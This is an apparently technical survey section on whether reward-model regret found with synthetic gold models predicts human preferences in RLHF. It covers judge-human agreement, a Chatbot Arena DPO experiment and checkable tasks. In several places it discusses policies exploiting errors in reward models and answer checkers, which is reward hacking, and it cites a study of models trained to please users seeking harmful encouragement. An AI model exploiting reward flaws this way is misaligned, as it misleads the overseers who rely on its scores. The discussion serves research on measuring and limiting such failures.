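The regret figures so far measure a policy's loss as scored by a gold reward model, but developers care about its loss as judged by people. The first is arguably a guide to the second because the experiments copy the steps of RLHF. Whether the labels come from a gold model or from people, the proxy goes wrong for the same reasons, such as too few comparisons, noisy labels or too small a network. If a proxy trained on ten times as many gold labels withstands more optimisation, a proxy trained on ten times as many human labels probably will too.

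This argument supports claims about the direction of an effect better than claims about its size. A regret of 30% depends on how well the proxy learned one particular gold model, and human preferences may be much harder to learn.

### How people differ from a gold model

A gold model is a neural network that gives each response a single score. A large enough proxy of the same kind could copy it exactly, so regret can fall to zero with enough data. Human preferences may not allow this, because majority preferences can form a cycle and a gold model's scores cannot. Suppose three annotators rank three responses as A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, however much data is collected, and the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score. It is also unclear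 what regret would mean for this group, because regret is measured against a true reward and the group has none.

Gold models also make mistakes, especially on responses unlike their training data, and optimisation tends to produce such responses. The gold-trained policy exploits the gold model's errors just as the proxy-trained policy exploits the proxy's. Part of the gain in the denominator of NDR may therefore not look like an improvement to people. Measured regret also leaves out errors that the gold model and the proxy share.

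People also disagree with each other, and a single score per response hides this. Suppose longer answers are worth one point more to 60% of users and one point less to the other 40%, for an average gain of 0.2 points. A policy that always writes long answers then has no regret against the average preference, although training has made it worse for 40% of its users.

### Checks with a different automated scorer

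Wen and colleagues tested part of their result outside the synthetic setting. They measured the accuracy of public reward models on RewardBench. For each of the 80 open-ended questions in MT-Bench, each reward model then picked the best of 32 responses from a Llama-3-Instruct model, and GPT-4o scored the picks. More accurate reward models tended to get higher scores, but reward models with similar accuracy could get quite different scores. Both findings match the synthetic experiments.

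The match is only qualitative, since Wen and colleagues describe the correlation as positive but give no coefficient in the text. Best-of-32 is also much weaker optimisation than the best-of-1,280 in their main experiment, with a KL divergence of 2.5 instead of 6.2. GPT-4o may also share some preferences with the reward models it was used to check. For example, the public preference dataset Nectar consists of rankings by GPT-4.

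Shang and colleagues got similar results with a second gold model and with a GPT model judging the finished policies. This is good evidence that the advantage of harm-aware accuracy isn't specific to ArmoRM, their first gold model. It is weaker evidence about human preferences, because all three scorers are language models trained to approximate human judgement, and they may fail in similar ways.

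### How well automated scorers agree with people

How well an AI judge agrees with people varies greatly with the quality it is scoring. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 language models to please simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour. GPT-4.1 mini scored how harmful the responses were, and the three researchers also rated 150 of them. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.786 between the judge and the researchers and 0.807 among the researchers.

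A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, supplied the training reward by predicting how satisfied each user would be. Eshuijs and colleagues checked these predictions only against another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They describe the agreement as low and suggest this is because the task is subjective. Predicted satisfaction is closer to what a reward model in RLHF has to estimate than harmfulness is.

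Even for harmfulness, agreement depended on the topic. On political questions the judge scored 0.844, above the researchers' 0.767, but on advice about risky behaviour it scored only 0.640, compared with their 0.796. It ranked the advice responses in much the same order as the researchers did but rated them as less harmful, averaging 2.5 on a five-point scale compared with the researchers' 3.3. A constant offset like this cancels out when regret is calculated, but an offset that is larger for one policy's style than for another's would change the result.

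*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports a similar contrast when five language models and three people rated answers to cultural questions. On answer quality, agreement between models and people was 0.418, or 88% of the 0.474 agreement among people. On two criteria that are more subjective, it was only 58% and 66% of the human level. Even 0.474 is low, so regret measured against one of these people could be quite different from regret measured against another.

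Recent judges do better on benchmarks with clearer answers than on open-ended conversation. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.898 on RewardBench but 0.511 on MT-Bench, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.879 and 0.489. Wen and colleagues ran their check on MT-Bench.

Telling a judge model what a person wants helps it a great deal in matching human ratings. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) gave a Qwen2.5-32B judge a list of what mattered to each user, and the judge then agreed with human raters on 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. These pairs were easy, though, since people gave the better responses an average of 0.97 and the worse ones 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

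Regret usually involves harder comparisons because it compares two optimised policies, both of which may write good responses. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) found that judges' scores bunch together at the top of the scale. The best and worst models in its strongest group were about 1.5 points apart, compared with about 3.5 points in its weakest group. Judges often agreed because they relied on the same surface features. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested judges on whether sources support the claims that cite them. On the cases where the judges disagreed, their ranking changed, and no single judge reliably matched the label that human reviewers settled on.

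### A check with human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct check in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, which introduces a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). They trained policies on different reward models and let the public compare the policies, to test whether PPE predicts which reward models produce good ones.

Frick and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the initial policy, write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. They then used each of nine public reward models to build a separate training set from these responses. For each prompt, the preferred response was the one the reward model scored highest, and the rejected response came from a random position in its ranking. They trained one copy of the initial policy on each set with DPO. They then put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the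 answers of two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

The table combines the results with figures from LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, which reports how well each reward model agreed with earlier human votes on difficult prompts. The Arena score is a Bradley-Terry strength on the scale used for chess ratings. The initial policy scored 1178.

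| Reward model | Agreement with single votes | Correlation with voters' ranking of 20 models | Arena score after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 | +38 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 | +31 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 | +26 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 | +22 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 | +11 |
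| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 | −2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 | −5 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 | −5 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 | −6 |

The effects are modest. A policy that leads the initial policy by 38 points wins about 55% of votes against it. Each score has a 95% interval of about ±10 points, and only the top four policies have intervals entirely above that of the initial policy. The intervals account for the limited number of votes but not for variation between training runs.

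The experiment supports one synthetic finding, that ranking accuracy predicts how good the trained policy will be. Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor that Frick and colleagues tested, with a Pearson correlation of up to 0.77, or 0.80 when they gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories. But with only nine reward models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 is about 0.2 to 0.95. Computed from the accuracies in the table, the correlation also drops from 0.71 for all nine reward models to 0.28 without the two Athene models.

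Other results agree less well with the synthetic findings. RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with the votes, whereas Wen and colleagues found a positive correlation with MT-Bench scores. One possible reason is that Frick and colleagues deliberately chose reward models with high RewardBench scores, so the scores varied little. The two studies also used different optimisation methods and judges. Larger reward models did not reliably produce better policies either. InternLM2-7B-Reward produced a clearly better policy than InternLM2-20B-Reward, and the 340-billion-parameter model came last. Gao and colleagues held the training data fixed while varying size, so this doesn't contradict their result, but it limits what a developer can infer from that result when choosing among public reward models.

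A scorer can rank models well and still be a poor reward for training. Of the nine scorers, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came closest to the voters' ranking of 20 models, but it agreed with the fewest individual votes, and training on it didn't help. Ranking models averages scores over many responses, which hides errors on individual ones, while DPO learns from individual pairs. For the same reason, a judge that ranks finished policies correctly may be unsuitable as the gold model for a regret experiment.

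Shang and colleagues treated ArmoRM's scores as the truth, and these results show how well those scores match human preferences. ArmoRM agreed with 60.6% of votes on difficult prompts, barely more than the 59.8% for a baseline that favours longer answers. Single votes are noisy, and even the best group of judges agreed with only 68.6%, so this comparison makes ArmoRM look worse than it is. Its ranking of the 20 models had a correlation of 0.89 with the voters' ranking, compared with 0.34 for the baseline. However, the policy trained on ArmoRM gained only 11 points with voters, and four other policies gained at least twice as much. If ArmoRM were the gold model in this experiment, its policy would be the comparator, and the policy trained on Athene-RM-70B might well show positive regret even though people liked it better.

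### Why votes and win rates do not give regret

Frick and colleagues' experiment ranks reward models by what people think of the resulting policies. It doesn't measure regret, because it didn't include a policy trained on human choices for the same prompts. Athene-RM-70B's gain of 38 points is the numerator of NDR. The regret would be 24% if training on human choices gained 50 points, and 75% if it gained 150. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scored 1228 in the same test, can't serve as the comparator because it is a different and much larger model.

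The ratios between NDRs can still be calculated from the votes, because all nine policies would share the missing denominator. Athene-RM-8B's NDR is 31/38, or about 0.82, times Athene-RM-70B's.

The missing policy could be trained with DPO, which needs labels only for a fixed set of responses, but the labels would be expensive. Finding the best of 16 responses takes at least 15 human comparisons, so 8,000 prompts would require at least 120,000, about ten times the number of votes in the experiment. Several people would have to judge each pair to reduce the noise. This approach doesn't work with PPO, because the policy keeps generating new responses that need scores.

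Win rates from a language model judge, a common way to evaluate trained policies in 2026, also don't measure regret. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a typical example, compares ways of choosing training pairs for online DPO and calculates win rates with judges from the GPT-5 family. A win rate of 60% against the initial policy shows that the judge prefers the new policy, but not how much better a policy trained on the judge's own preferences would have been. Researchers could train that comparator, because a judge can label as many pairs as the budget allows. They would then be measuring regret against the judge, which has all the problems of a gold model.

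The comparator for best-of-n needs no training. In Wen and colleagues' MT-Bench check, GPT-4o could have scored all 32 responses to each of the 80 questions, or 2,560 responses for one round of questions. The best scores would have supplied the denominator.

### Tasks with checkable answers

A maths problem with a known answer or a coding problem with tests provides a true reward that isn't another neural network. PPE includes such tasks. Frick and colleagues gave four language models questions on general knowledge, maths, science, coding and instruction-following, collected 32 responses to each question from each model, and checked every response automatically. They then plotted how often a reward model picked a correct response as the number of responses to choose from grew from 1 to 32, and how often at least one of those responses was correct.

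The gap between these two curves is best-of-n regret before normalisation. One of the paper's metrics, the "error with respect to ground truth", averages the squared difference between the score of the reward model's pick and the best available score. Every score is 0 or 1, so squaring doesn't change the size of the gap, and the metric equals the average gap. PPE therefore measures a form of regret on checkable tasks, although the paper doesn't use that term.

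Normalising the regret requires the initial policy's accuracy, which is how often a random response is correct. Athene-RM-70B's picks were correct about 65% of the time on average. A perfect scorer choosing from all 32 responses would always be right, because Frick and colleagues removed prompts without a correct response. If a random response had been correct 45% of the time, NDR would be (0.65 − 0.45)/(1 − 0.45), or 0.36, and the regret would be 64%. The researchers also removed most prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct, so this figure would apply only to prompts of medium difficulty.

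Checkable tasks also allow regret experiments with reinforcement learning. Shang and colleagues ran one, though they didn't call it that. They added two instructions to each prompt, such as starting the response with a verb, and counted a response as correct only if it followed both. They trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B on this true reward and another on a proxy that gave half a point for each instruction followed.

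The sign of the regret depended on the task. When one instruction was much easier than the other at the start, the policy trained on the proxy could learn only the easy one. It then rarely earned the true reward, so regret was close to 100% if the policy trained on the true reward learned both. When the two instructions were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked well and regret was small. In some cases the policy learned both instructions from the proxy but not from the true reward, which made regret negative. These results confirm, without a gold reward model, that regret depends on the initial policy as well as on the proxy.

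Tasks with checkable answers leave out most of what RLHF is for. A correct proof can be unreadable, and two correct answers earn the same reward for correctness even if one is much clearer. Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on human votes predicted the Arena scores better than accuracy on checkable tasks did, and they note that people don't always prefer the correct answer. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives creative writing and open-ended instructions as examples of tasks without checkable answers.

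Errors may also arise differently in the two kinds of task. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models rarely reached a correct maths answer through faulty reasoning. When they chose the better of two responses, however, their correct choices often came with flawed reasons (26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet). With only two options, a model can be right by luck or because of an irrelevant feature, and a policy can learn to exploit that feature. Low regret on maths problems is therefore poor evidence of low regret on tasks such as comforting a friend who has lost a job.

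The checks are also imperfect. Shang and colleagues point out that rewards for maths usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer. A policy that exploits such a flaw would look better than it is, as would one that exploits a flaw in a gold model, but a person can inspect and fix the checking code.

### Tests to run before applying a result to people

A researcher with a synthetic result can test whether it is likely to hold for people without repeating the whole experiment on human labels:

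- Let people compare the gold-trained policy with the initial policy. If they don't prefer it, the denominator of NDR isn't a gain by human standards. About 800 votes give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%.
- Let people compare the best and worst proxy-trained policies. If their order differs from the gold model's, the ranking of proxies shouldn't be carried over.
- Measure how often the gold model agrees with people on responses from the optimised policies, not just on a benchmark, and compare this with how often people agree with each other. Do this separately for each quality that matters, such as correctness, tone and harmlessness.
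- Repeat the experiment with a gold model from a different base model and different training data. A conclusion that changes with the gold model is unlikely to hold for people.
- Run the same proxies on a task with checkable answers. A claim about how regret changes with optimisation or data should hold there too, even if the size of the regret differs.
- Calculate the human results separately for groups of users who want different things. A small average loss can hide a large one for some of them.
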